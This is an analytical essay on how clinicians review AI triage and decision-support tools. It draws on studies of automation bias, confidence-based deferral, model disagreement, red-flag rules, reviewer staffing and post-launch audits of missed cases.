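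Inattention is only part of the problem. Suppose a phrase is 20 times as common in messages from patients who need referral as in messages from those who don't. In a test where half of the cleared patients are ill, the phrase raises the probability of illness from 50% to 95%, and any doctor would act on it. Among the practice's cleared messages, the same phrase raises the probability from 0.1% to 2.2%. With a referral threshold of 2%, the doctor should still refer, but will make about 45 needless referrals for every ill patient found, and few people keep overruling a machine when they are wrong that often.

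Values of *r* from experiments are therefore likely to be too high for routine work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias also varies with the task, the interface and how far people are held accountable, so a figure from one service may not hold in another.

### Good and bad advice in Kenyan clinics

Before the randomised trial of AI Consult in Kenya, researchers examined how clinicians had used an earlier version in the same 16 clinics. Clinical officers using that version pressed a button to get GPT-4o's comments on their notes. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), trained physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024.

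The physicians judged 115 of the model's responses (7.8%) potentially harmful, including 37 that could have caused serious harm. Clinicians set the harmful advice aside in 48 cases. In the other 67 (58%), it reached the final notes, in full in 25 cases and in part in 42. Follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result. About a third of the harmful responses left out a critical possible diagnosis, the kind of error that leads to missed cases. One response failed to suggest a pregnancy test for a 28-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen.

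The model also caught clinicians' mistakes. The physicians found a safety concern in the initial notes of 547 records, and the model's advice led clinicians to remove or reduce the risk in 118 of them (22%). The paper's abstract describes all 118 risks as fully mitigated, but according to its results, 67 were fully mitigated and 51 partly. In another 362 records, clinicians kept a risky plan despite helpful advice from the model.

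Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on beneficial advice, 58% against 22%. Inertia could explain much of that gap. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, they found that most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who changes nothing counts as having adopted harmful advice if the model endorsed a bad plan, and as having ignored good advice if the model objected to it. Clinicians made no changes in 62% of all records, so both counts would be high even if clinicians had no preference for harmful advice.

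On this reading, the main weakness is that the clinician and the model can make the same error. When they do, no disagreement prompts a second look, and review adds nothing. The later trial also suggests inertia, since the officers there often disregarded red alerts that physicians considered sound. That behaviour raises *d* in the formula.

### Overrides in Spanish retinal screening

Clinicians in Navarre, in northern Spain, did worse when they overruled a retinal screening tool. Since July 2020, the four general practitioners who do the diabetic eye screening there have seen a proposal from the hospital's own AI before looking at the images. *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* covers 22,962 screenings from July 2020 to the end of 2023.

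The doctors accepted nearly all of the AI's proposals not to refer, but only 49% of its proposals to refer. An ophthalmologist who didn't know the earlier decisions graded 328 of the rejected referrals and judged that 306 (93%) needed referral. In these cases the doctor had seen mild damage, just short of the referral threshold, so the 93% may not apply to all rejected referrals. It also rests on one specialist's opinion. When three of the hospital's ophthalmologists graded another set of images, each identified between 78% and 93% of the eyes that the majority of the other graders considered referable.

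Overrides in the other direction were rare and mostly wrong too. The doctors referred 180 patients whom the AI had proposed to clear. The ophthalmologists who saw them found no sign of retinopathy in 150 (83%) and confirmed moderate disease in only two. *r* can't be calculated from this study because nobody re-examined the patients whom both the AI and the doctor had cleared. The more of those patients had disease, the lower *r* would be.

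The rejected referrals seem to have affected many patients. One doctor followed 23% of the AI's referral proposals, and 3.8% of that doctor's patients went on to an in-person eye examination. Another doctor followed 87%, and 13.3% of that doctor's patients went on to an examination. Both screened random patients from the same population. If the first doctor's 10,543 screenings had led to examinations at the second doctor's rate, about 1,400 patients would have had one instead of 400, though some of those examinations would have been because of poor photographs rather than disease.

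These doctors were weak reviewers because they were less accurate than the tool. In a sample of 122 patients from 2019, before the doctors had the AI, they referred 13 of the 30 who needed a referral, and the AI would have referred 28. Working with the tool probably improved their decisions. Between 2018–19 and 2022–23, the share of screenings that led to an in-person examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%, while the doctors referred 13% fewer patients. There was no control group, so something else may have contributed. The researchers argue that the AI could now do the first level of screening alone, which would reduce human viewings of image sets by a factor of 4.3. Their evidence suggests that doctors miss more cases by rejecting the AI's referrals than they catch by adding their own.

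### Whether vigilance can be the safeguard

Some hospital technology leaders no longer count on human review. In Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge*, Sri Adusumalli, the chief health information officer of Penn Medicine in Philadelphia, says that "we humans are terrible at vigilance of algorithms and other technology tools" and that there are not enough humans to do it, while acknowledging that hospitals treat the "human in the loop" as a safeguard. Michael Pfeffer, who holds a similar post at Stanford Health Care, considers human review neither feasible nor necessary in every instance, because physicians increasingly trust AI and will not check each summary and citation.

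Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues go further in an August 2026 *JAMA* article. According to a summary by epocrates, they think AI alone will probably soon do better at five basic cognitive tasks in medicine than either physicians or AI under physicians' control. If so, a reviewer's changes would on average make decisions worse, as the doctors' overrides did in Navarre.

Defenders of human review argue that a clinician is an independent check, with different training from the model and sometimes more information. Dermatologists who rechecked skin lesions caught cancers that the software had cleared, and Kenyan clinicians kept 48 pieces of harmful advice out of their patients' notes. Defenders also argue that someone must answer for the decision. NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) reports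 that clinicians in the Kenyan trial remained responsible for every diagnosis, prescription and referral. Epocrates notes that regulation and liability rules also assume a supervising human.

The first argument depends on *r*, and the evidence supports a modest version of it. If reviewers catch between a third and 60% of the misses they see, reading every cleared message would cut the 10 misses in the screening example to between four and seven. That reduction is worthwhile for a dangerous illness, but it would not make up for a poor model. With a sensitivity of 70%, the model would miss 30 patients, and reviewers would still miss 12 to 20 of them. Adusumalli is right that a service should not accept a model on the assumption that staff will catch what it misses.

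The argument from responsibility does not depend on *r*, so it is weak as a case for safety. Naming a doctor as responsible for 8,920 cleared messages gives patients someone to complain about, but the doctor may have had little chance of spotting the 10 misses among them. Responsibility is fairer when it falls on people who can change the result, such as those who chose the model, set its threshold and decided how many messages a reviewer must check per hour.

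### Making review better

The best-known remedy is to have clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. But the physicians in the dermatology study did this and still gave up 17 of their 48 correct answers when the model disagreed, so it is not enough by itself. A service could protect those first judgements by recording them and referring the patient if either the clinician or the model would refer. Like the cautious rule for repeated runs, this would catch more ill patients but also refer more healthy ones.

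A randomised trial found no overall advantage in having physicians give their own answer before seeing the AI's. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians work through vignettes with a customised version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first.

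This is consistent with the case for judging first, because the AI alone scored nearly 90% and nobody had planted errors in its answers. When advice is usually right, relying on it raises the average score. Independent judgement matters when the advice is wrong, and the trial had too few such cases to measure the benefit.

Everett and colleagues also found that physicians' answers can influence the AI's. When physicians entered their own answers first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A service that wants two independent opinions should therefore keep the clinician's view out of the model's prompt and the model's view off the clinician's screen.

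Warnings about particular cases can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three other language models. These physicians' reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot show which of the two cues worked. The traffic light may also work less well in practice, because other models can detect planted errors more easily than ones they would have made themselves. A green light on a wrongly cleared patient could then make the reviewer less likely to object.

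Citations carry the same risk. In the dermatology study, physicians who had the right answer kept it against the model's wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the advice, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the errors with plausible citations may have been harder to recognise. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can also increase over-reliance, but can reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task. For triage, that favours showing the patient's own words, with the relevant phrases marked, over a fluent paragraph on why the patient can wait.

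In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists who gave in to wrong advice made estimates that were further from the truth when they were under time pressure, but time pressure did not make them give in more often.

None of these measures helps if the patient's message lacks the key fact. Even a reviewer with no automation bias may clear the woman with the ache around her navel unless they phone her and ask what she left out.

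## Choosing which cases a clinician reviews

Few practices could have a clinician read all 8,920 cleared messages to find 10 missed patients, so most would have to read a selection. The benefit depends on how many of the misses the selection contains, which is *c* in the formula for final sensitivity. A random tenth of the cleared patients would contain about a tenth of the misses. The tenth about whom the model is least certain should contain more, if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

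### Keeping a case or passing it on

In selective classification, a model gives each decision a confidence score. If the score meets a cut-off, the decision stands. Otherwise, a clinician reviews the case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this method to work by Chow in 1970. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides without review. If it decides 8,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 160 of them wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on those cases is 2%. A stricter cut-off lowers coverage and usually lowers the error rate too.

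Learning to defer also takes into account who receives the case. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being wrong about each of two patients. A dermatologist looking at the first patient's photograph would be wrong 5% of the time, so passing the case on is worthwhile. The second patient is the woman with the ache around her navel. A doctor who reads the same short message might also be wrong 20% of the time, in which case passing it on would not reduce the chance of error. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly notes that a deferral rate does not measure what happens to the deferred cases.

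The error rate on kept cases can also fall while the model still misses ill patients. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model's accuracy on gastrointestinal images rose from 68.3% to 85.2% when it kept only the quarter with the most certain predictions. Most of the gain came from healthy patients, and the model still missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept. A service should therefore check how many ill patients the model clears without review. *CURA* (2026) reports such a figure, the expected number of missed events per 1,000 patients the model handles alone.

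### What a good selection could recover

The following figures are illustrative. Of 10,000 patients, 100 need referral and the model misses eight of them. With a specificity of 90%, it clears 8,918 patients, including those eight. Suppose the least certain tenth of the cleared patients contains five of the eight misses, and a reviewer catches 80% of the misses they see. The table also includes a red-flag rule, described below, which sends another 268 patients for review and picks up one more miss.

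| Cleared patients reviewed | Reads | Misses among them | Misses recovered | Final sensitivity | Reads per miss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 92% | – |
| A random tenth | 892 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 92.6% | about 1,390 |
| The least certain tenth | 892 | 5 | 4 | 96% | 223 |
| The least certain tenth and red flags | 1,160 | 6 | 4.8 | 96.8% | 242 |
| All | 8,918 | 8 | 6.4 | 98.4% | about 1,390 |

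Reviewing the tenth of cases the AI is least certain about finds more than half as many missed patients as reviewing every case. But it is generous to assume that clinicians catch 80% of the missed cases they review. At the 34% implied by the dermatology experiment, reviewing the same 892 cases would find fewer than two missed patients and raise sensitivity only to 93.7%.

Emergency records suggest that the fifth of cases a model is least certain about can contain more than half of its misses. *CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on vital signs, other basic data and the wording of the main complaint, using a database of 418,100 emergency visits. The model under-triaged 9.6% of test patients when it decided every case. When it passed on the least certain 20%, it under-triaged 4.7% of the rest. Per 1,000 patients, that is 96 under-triaged when it decided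 every case and 38 among the 800 it kept, so the 200 it passed on included about 60% of the under-triaged patients. The share was similar in a second database. Staff urgency levels were the reference standard, so these counts leave out any misses that the model shared with staff.

### Calibrated probabilities

The simplest rule is to review patients whose predicted risk is close to the referral threshold. A service can refer patients above the threshold, send those in a band just below it to a clinician, and clear the rest. This requires the model's probabilities to be calibrated, so that, for example, about 10% of patients given a 10% risk actually need referral.

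The confidence that a language model reports often fails this test. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5, and they mostly answered 5, so a cut-off could separate almost none of the cases. The probabilities of the words in an answer can also mislead. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", which it wrote as five tokens. The first token, "Ant", had a very low probability, but the other four were almost certain to follow it, which raised the average to 0.754. A one-letter triage category largely avoids this problem.

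Developers can correct a confidence score with Platt scaling. They take cases with known answers and fit two numbers, *A* and *B*, so that

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*A* · ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *B*))

matches how often the model was right, where *s* is the original score. If *A* is 0.5 and *B* is 0, a score of 95% becomes 81%. As long as *A* is positive, patients stay in the same order of risk. Calibration therefore helps a service that reviews everyone between, say, 1% and 3%, but makes no difference to one that always reviews the riskiest tenth of its cleared patients.

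Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026), in *ConfTriage*, applied this method to 955 lung nodules from a public collection of CT scans. A language model read a description of each nodule and estimated whether it was malignant. The descriptions were based on radiologists' ratings of features such as edge and texture, so people had already done the visual work. Platt scaling halved the average calibration error, from 0.085 to 0.042. The system kept the language model's answer for 76.5% of the nodules and passed the other 23.5% to a second AI model trained on images, not to a clinician. The combination was right on 86.9% of nodules, compared with 83.0% for the best language model alone and 85.1% for the image model alone. Since the combination was wrong on 13.1% of all nodules, the error rate among those not passed on was at most about 17%.

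ConfTriage comes with a formal guarantee. With 95% probability, the true error rate is no higher than the observed rate plus

√(ln(20) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of test cases. Islam and colleagues tested the system on five groups of 191 nodules, which gives a margin of 8.9 percentage points. The guaranteed limit was therefore 21.9% on average and 25.6% for the worst group. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 15,000 cases.

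The guarantee assumes that the test nodules are independent and come from the same population as future patients' nodules. This is only approximately true even within the study, because some patients had several nodules and the researchers chose the cut-off using predictions from all five groups. The limit applies to false alarms and missed cancers combined. The malignancy labels were radiologists' opinions, not biopsy results, and the researchers left out nodules that the radiologists had rated as indeterminate, which are the borderline cases a triage system most needs to handle.

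A more basic problem for screening is that ConfTriage sends clinicians only the nodules with a malignancy probability between 22% and 78%. It treats a nodule with a 20% probability as confidently benign, although NICE recommends urgent referral for symptoms that carry a 3% risk of cancer. A band centred on 50% suits a system that treats missed cancers and false alarms as equally bad. For screening, the band should lie just below the referral threshold.

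An image model with a suitable uncertainty score did well in breast screening. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past mammograms in which AI decided the cases it was confident about and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists would still have read 61.9% of the examinations, and cancer detection would have stayed about the same, according to *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy*. Healthcare in Europe reports that the AI would have confidently cleared one of the 332 cancers originally found at screening, a count that excludes cancers the original radiologists missed.

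### Disagreement between runs

A service can also run each case several times and send a clinician the cases whose answers differ. As with voting across runs, this works best for close calls. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested a system that answers each medical exam question eight times. If the answers differ, it looks up evidence and tries again until all eight agree or it reaches a limit. The agreed answer was wrong 13.4% of the time when the answers agreed at once and 58.2% of the time when agreement took four rounds, so early disagreement was a useful warning.

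All eight answers agreed at once on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, but 100 of those 746 unanimous answers were wrong. On a harder, expert-level exam, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. This can happen because, as *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* explains, agreement measures how strongly a model prefers one answer over the others it could give, which may differ from how likely that answer is in real patients. If a patient reports only a fever, flu, a cold and pneumonia should all remain possible, but a model that has seen far more text about one of them may choose it every time.

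Consistency is also a poor basis for choosing a model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) reports that models which applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their scores on medical tests.

### Disagreement between models

A second model can catch errors that the first makes confidently, if the two have different weaknesses. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measures how improbable one model's answer is according to another. On general-knowledge questions, this measure identified errors better than the first model's own uncertainty did for 12 of 15 pairs of models.

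Shared mistakes limit this trigger, just as they limit polling several models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so the trigger may become less useful as models improve.

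In *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested using agreement between models to decide which patient messages a person reviews. They sorted 300 messages from a public collection of online consultations into four levels of urgency, then had pairs of models label each message. If the two labels matched, the system accepted the label. Otherwise, it sent the message to a person.

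Across five pairs, the models disagreed on 32.0% to 42.7% of messages. Of the labels they agreed on, only 53.8% to 59.9% were correct. Reliability depended heavily on the label:

| Label given by both models | Share correct, lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|
| Self-care | 91–98% |
| Routine appointment | 54–63% |
| Clinician review within 24–48 hours | 24–27% |
| Emergency | 45–56% |

Most of the errors behind the low figure for clinician review within 24 to 48 hours were over-triage. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, for example, both gave this label to 66 messages, and were wrong on 49. GPT-4o-mini missed only 10 emergencies in the whole test, so at least 39 of those 49 patients needed less urgent care than the label indicated. A clinician reading these messages could correct the label, but an emergency among them should not wait 48 hours to be read.

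Zhou and Li suggest that a service might accept a self-care label when two models agree on it, with audits, and have people review urgent and emergency labels. If a clinician read everything except the messages that both models labelled self-care, the service would close 16% to 25% of messages unread, depending on the pair. Between one and seven of the 300 patients would wrongly receive self-care advice. None of them was an emergency, because the best model set-ups never rated an emergency that low. But the sample is small. The best pair was wrong about one of the 47 messages that both models labelled self-care, which is compatible with a true error rate of up to 11%.

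The models were small or are now outdated, and newer ones may do better. The correct labels are also uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested them and the two researchers changed 38%, but no clinicians settled the disputed cases. Zhou and Li also assumed that the reviewer was always right when they estimated how well models and reviewers perform together. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* takes a more realistic approach by repeating its simulation with reviewers who are right 100%, 90% and 80% of the time.

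### Missing facts and unfamiliar patients

Some messages should go to a person because they leave out something important, which models are not good at noticing. *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) adapted real consultations so that patients revealed their symptoms in stages. When the right response was to ask for more information, 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% when instructed to be brief, safe and focused on the next action. Their most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment straight away. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam, 2026) found that models' confidence is also a poor warning, because it hardly changed when clinically important information was missing, even though their accuracy fell.

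A fixed list of required facts is safer. For a 34-year-old woman with abdominal pain, the software could be set not to clear her until it has recorded whether she might be pregnant, whether the pain has moved and whether she has a fever. An unanswered question should lead to a follow-up message or a phone call. The list adds time for every patient, and it misses any fact that nobody thought to include.

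Software can also check whether the information in a patient's record is consistent. CRS-Triage compares the urgency suggested by the vital signs and other basic data with the urgency suggested by the complaint. When Qiang and colleagues replaced complaints with those of patients at other urgency levels, the size of this mismatch distinguished altered records from unaltered ones with an area under the curve of 0.82. Real contradictions may be subtler than these artificial ones.

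A rule can also send a case to a clinician when the patient is unlike those on whom developers tested the model. The rule can name a group, as NICE did when it required a second read of DERM's decisions for people with black or brown skin. It can also be statistical. COMPOSER, the sepsis prediction tool described in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, compares each patient with stored examples of people with and without sepsis, and makes no prediction if the patient is too unlike them. A rule that names a group is easier to audit, but it fails if the record does not show who belongs to the group. A statistical check can only detect differences in the data it receives.

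Such checks can also respond too weakly. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* tested a model on skin images from a different source. The model kept fewer cases, 11.5% instead of 32.4%, but its error rate on the kept cases still rose from 2.1% to 7.0%.

The same study used conformal prediction, a method that lists possible diagnoses for each patient. The list is guaranteed to include the right diagnosis at a chosen rate, provided that new patients resemble those used to calibrate the method. The chosen rate was 90%, but the lists for the new images included the right diagnosis 84.2% of the time. A service should therefore not rely on such a guarantee until it has repeated the calibration on its own patients.

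### The confident miss

The main objection to reviewing only uncertain cases is that a model can be consistently and confidently wrong, and no uncertainty rule will send such a case to a clinician. The psychiatric chatbots that Weilnhammer and colleagues tested missed emergencies in this way. In the illustrative calculation, three of the eight missed patients are outside the least certain tenth of cases.

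Wang and colleagues tried to find confident errors by looking for evidence against each unanimous answer and rerunning the question. Across three sets of exam questions, the majority answer changed for 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. At those rates, the check would flag 14 to 27 of the 100 confident errors on MedQA, along with 21 to 36 correct answers. The check took a median of nearly two minutes per question.

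They then combined this check with a measure of whether the eight explanations supported one another, and set a cut-off intended to keep the error rate below 15%. The system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. The limit again depends on future questions resembling the calibration questions, and 15% would be far too high for patients whose cases nobody reviews. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so larger models handling patients' messages might behave differently.

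Other safeguards do not depend on the model's confidence. A red-flag rule sends a patient to a clinician, or straight to emergency care, whenever certain words or answers appear. Zhou and Li used similar keyword lists, with phrases such as "can't breathe" and "crushing chest pain", to find likely emergencies for their test set. They gave less weight to messages containing past-tense words, since someone who had a seizure last year may not need help now. A rule for sudden severe headache or swollen lips would have caught patients whom gpt-4o-mini consistently under-triaged in Harada's audit.

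Red-flag rules are weakest for patients without a classic sign, such as the woman with the ache around her navel or someone who is slowly getting worse. They may also add little to a good model. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, three chatbots recognised every case that an existing red-flag scale classed as urgent, and erred only on less urgent ones. In the illustrative calculation, clinicians read 335 extra cases for each patient the rule recovers, which is a reasonable amount of work to protect against an obvious and dangerous mistake.

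Lowering the referral threshold also catches some confident misses. If the service in the example referred the least certain tenth outright, it would catch all five missed patients in that group instead of four, but also refer 887 people who did not need referral. In one test, Qiang and colleagues trained their model to treat under-triage as five times as bad as over-triage instead of equally bad. Per 1,000 visits, it under-triaged 50 fewer patients and over-triaged 59 more. This exchange is good if the extra patients only wait in a busier queue, but worse if they need invasive tests. A lower threshold would still miss patients whom the model rates far below it.

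Random sampling gives every cleared patient the same chance of review, however confident the model was. It finds very few missed cases. In the example, 8,026 cleared patients fall outside the least certain tenth, and three of them are misses. If the service screened 10,000 people a month, a clinician who read 500 of these records at random each month would find a missed case in about one month out of five. The main benefit is information about the types of patient the model misses, which staff can use to search past records for similar cases and to write a new red-flag rule.

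## Running the review: staffing, audit, safety nets and legal duties

A rule for selecting cases protects patients only if a clinician reads those cases in time. The pathway below is for a general practice that uses a language model to sort online messages. It draws on the evidence about reviewers, and its time limits are examples.

### From the message to the decision

The woman with the ache around her navel sends her message at 8:30 on Monday, and the model classifies it as self-care. Before any advice goes out, the software checks for a list of required facts, finds no information about pregnancy, and puts her in the review queue. She gets an automatic reply saying that a clinician will look at her message by 12:30, with instructions for what to do if the pain gets worse before then.

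The reviewer can be a nurse or a doctor, but must be used to triaging such patients and able to book an appointment without asking anyone. The screen first shows the woman's own words, her age and her relevant history. Her message lacks a key fact, so the reviewer should phone her before deciding. The software shows the model's urgency level only after the reviewer has recorded one. If either level warrants a referral, the practice refers her.

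A single reviewer should be able to raise a patient's urgency. Lowering it is riskier, as the rejected referrals in Navarre suggest, so the reviewer should first speak to the patient or get a second clinician to agree. A named senior doctor should settle any disagreement the same day.

| Model's decision | What happens at once | When a clinician reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The patient gets an instruction to call an ambulance | Within 15 minutes, by phone, to check that they have called |
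| Urgent | The software holds a same-day appointment | Within one hour |
| Cleared, but selected for review | The patient gets interim advice and the message stays open | Within four hours |
| Cleared and not selected | The patient gets advice and a way to reach a person | Only if in the random sample, within two working days |

The ambulance instruction goes out before any review, because waiting for a reviewer would delay the ambulance. Each time limit starts when the patient presses send. If the practice is closed, it has to say so on the form and direct patients to a service that is open.

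### How many cases a reviewer can read

Suppose the 10,000 patients in the last example arrive over 20 working days, or 500 a day. The model flags 54 of them and clears 446, and the selection rule sends 58 of the cleared patients for review. One doctor has three hours a day to review both groups. Reading the 54 flagged messages at two minutes each takes 108 minutes, which leaves 72 minutes for the 58 cleared ones.

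| Time per cleared message | Messages the doctor can read | Share of the 446 | Selected messages left unread each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 72 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 minutes | 36 | 8% | 22 |
| 5 minutes | 14 | 3% | 44 |

At two minutes a message, the doctor quickly falls behind. If the doctor takes the oldest messages first, the 22 left over on Monday use up most of Tuesday's time, and from Wednesday nobody gets a same-day review. A patient with appendicitis whose message the doctor doesn't reach until Thursday is a missed case, even though the rule selected her and the doctor then spots the danger. If all 58 selected patients get a review in time, sensitivity rises from 92% to 96.8%. If only 36 do, and the misses are spread evenly among the 58, it reaches about 95%. If none do, it stays at 92%.

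An unread message should therefore never be cleared automatically when its time runs out. The practice could book the patient an appointment instead, but 22 more appointments a day would add 41% to the 54 the model already generates. A clinician could review the same messages in another 44 minutes a day. If the practice can provide neither, it should select fewer patients for review and openly accept the higher miss rate.

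Review capacity also needs to exceed the average workload, because messages arrive unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, the average time from arrival to decision is *t* / (1 − *u*), where *t* is the reading time and *u* is the share of the reviewer's time in use. With two-minute reviews, that is 10 minutes at 80% use, 40 minutes at 95% and 100 minutes at 98%.

There must also be enough staff to act on what the review finds. According to Becker's Hospital Review, a team at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia built AI to search a year of MRI scans for possible neurological conditions, and the team is too small for the number of patients the AI now finds. Stanford Health Care estimates beforehand how many more specialists a tool would require.

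### Finding misses after launch

Random review of cleared patients takes a lot of reading. In the example, a clinician who spends two minutes on each message finds about one miss in every 37 hours of reading. If 500 random reads in a month find no misses, that shows only that the model probably missed fewer than about 54 of the patients cleared that month. Reading 25 messages a day also takes 50 minutes daily, which the staffing figures above do not include.

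A quicker way to find misses is to link the practice's records to later hospital admissions and diagnoses. The practice, or a regional body with access to both sets of records, looks for patients who went to hospital within, say, a week of being cleared by the model. A clinician then reads each patient's original message, because some of them fell ill only after sending it.

*Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED Using eTriggers* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reading such a search takes. The study used two record triggers at nine hospitals in one US health system. The first finds patients who returned and were admitted within 72 hours of being sent home from an emergency department. The second finds patients who needed intensive care within 24 hours of going to an ordinary ward. Two emergency physicians from a panel of five independently judged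 whether each record showed a missed chance to make a correct or timely diagnosis.

| | Sent home, admitted within 72 hours | Ward patient, intensive care within 24 hours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters reviewed | 191 | 97 | 288 |
| Missed diagnoses | 21 (11.0%) | 18 (18.6%) | 39 (13.5%) |
| Reading time per missed diagnosis | 45.5 minutes | 26.9 minutes | 37 minutes |

The times assume one reader spending the median of five minutes on each record, so double reading, as in the study, would double them. The study's missed diagnoses occurred in ordinary care rather than through a model's errors, but a triage service could run the same kind of search. It could not use the results to calculate its miss rate, because the triggers don't capture patients who recovered, died at home or went to a hospital outside the network.

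Marks and colleagues also tested whether language models could sort the records before a physician read them. The best model for each trigger, with a cut-off that kept at least 80% of the missed diagnoses, would have reduced one physician's reading time from 24 hours to 12.2, but up to seven of the 39 missed diagnoses would have gone unread. The team chose the models and cut-offs on the same records it used to measure the saving, so a hospital that copied them might save less time.

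GPT-5 mini had the highest agreement with the physicians but was a poor choice for this work. Its agreement with them was almost as high as their agreement with one another, yet it identified only 10 of the 39 missed diagnoses. Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest agreement and identified 28. Most of the records contained no missed diagnosis, so a model that almost never flags one will usually match the physicians.

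### An audit of 20,000 chatbot sessions

A language model can also search every conversation, including those of people who never reach a hospital. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Four of the six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

Ash has two safeguards: a separate classifier scans what users write and displays a banner with crisis resources when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, and the conversational model can also give out a crisis line. The researchers took 20,000 sessions from users who had agreed to share them and had a language model (the "judge") check each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Psychologists then read the sessions that the judge had flagged and the classifier had missed.

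| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Positive runs needed to flag a session | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Sessions the judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| … of which the classifier had caught | 300 | 156 |
| … of which psychologists read | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed risk that the classifier had missed | 45 | 35 |
| … with no crisis resources from the chatbot either | 3 | 0 |

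The psychologists confirmed 80 sessions that the classifier had missed, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of them. One user had referred to self-harm only through a private code of shapes and colours. The classifier missed it, but the conversational model recognised it and offered help.

The other three sessions concerned self-harm without suicidal intent. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" as the session ended. In another, Ash got the user to commit to contacting someone but gave no hotline until two sessions later. In the last, Ash calmed the user without offering resources, although it had offered some a week earlier and did so again three days afterwards. That user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone. Stamatis and colleagues consider all three edge cases rather than true misses.

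They put the failure rate at 0.38%, or three of the 800 sessions the judge flagged. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of those sessions. Excluding these, the rate is three in 536, or 0.56%, if every session the classifier caught involved a real risk. On the same assumption, the classifier alone missed 15% of the sessions with a risk, so the second layer was essential.

Even 0.56% is a lower bound, because nobody read the 19,200 sessions that the judge had not flagged. The researchers acknowledge that their own figure is a lower bound too. If the judge and both layers of Ash overlooked the same indirect remark, the audit counted that session as safe. The fall from three failures to none is also weak evidence of improvement, since under the December rule nobody read sessions with one or two positive runs. Reading a few hundred unflagged sessions at random would have put an upper limit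 on the failures. If 300 of them had contained no failures, the limit would have been about 1% of the unflagged sessions, or 192.

### After a change of model or prompt

A service needs a fixed set of test cases with agreed answers to check quickly whether an update has made a model less safe, because searching live records for misses is too slow. It needs to run these tests before every change of model, prompt or answer format, and on a regular schedule in case the supplier changes something without announcing it.

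Upgrading a model can change how many missed diagnoses a review finds. In the emergency-department study, Marks and colleagues gave every model the same prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 identified 28 of the 39 missed diagnoses, and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identified 19. The newer model ranked the records by risk about as well, but it answered "yes" only when the evidence was stronger. A hospital that made this switch without changing its prompt would have lost nearly a third of its detections.

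Most of the test cases should lie close to the referral threshold. In the earlier noise model, an update that slightly lowered every score would add about 19 misses per 100 borderline patients who need referral, which is hard to overlook. It would add only about five per 100 clear cases, which could be mistaken for chance. The set should still include some clear emergencies, because errors on those are the most dangerous.

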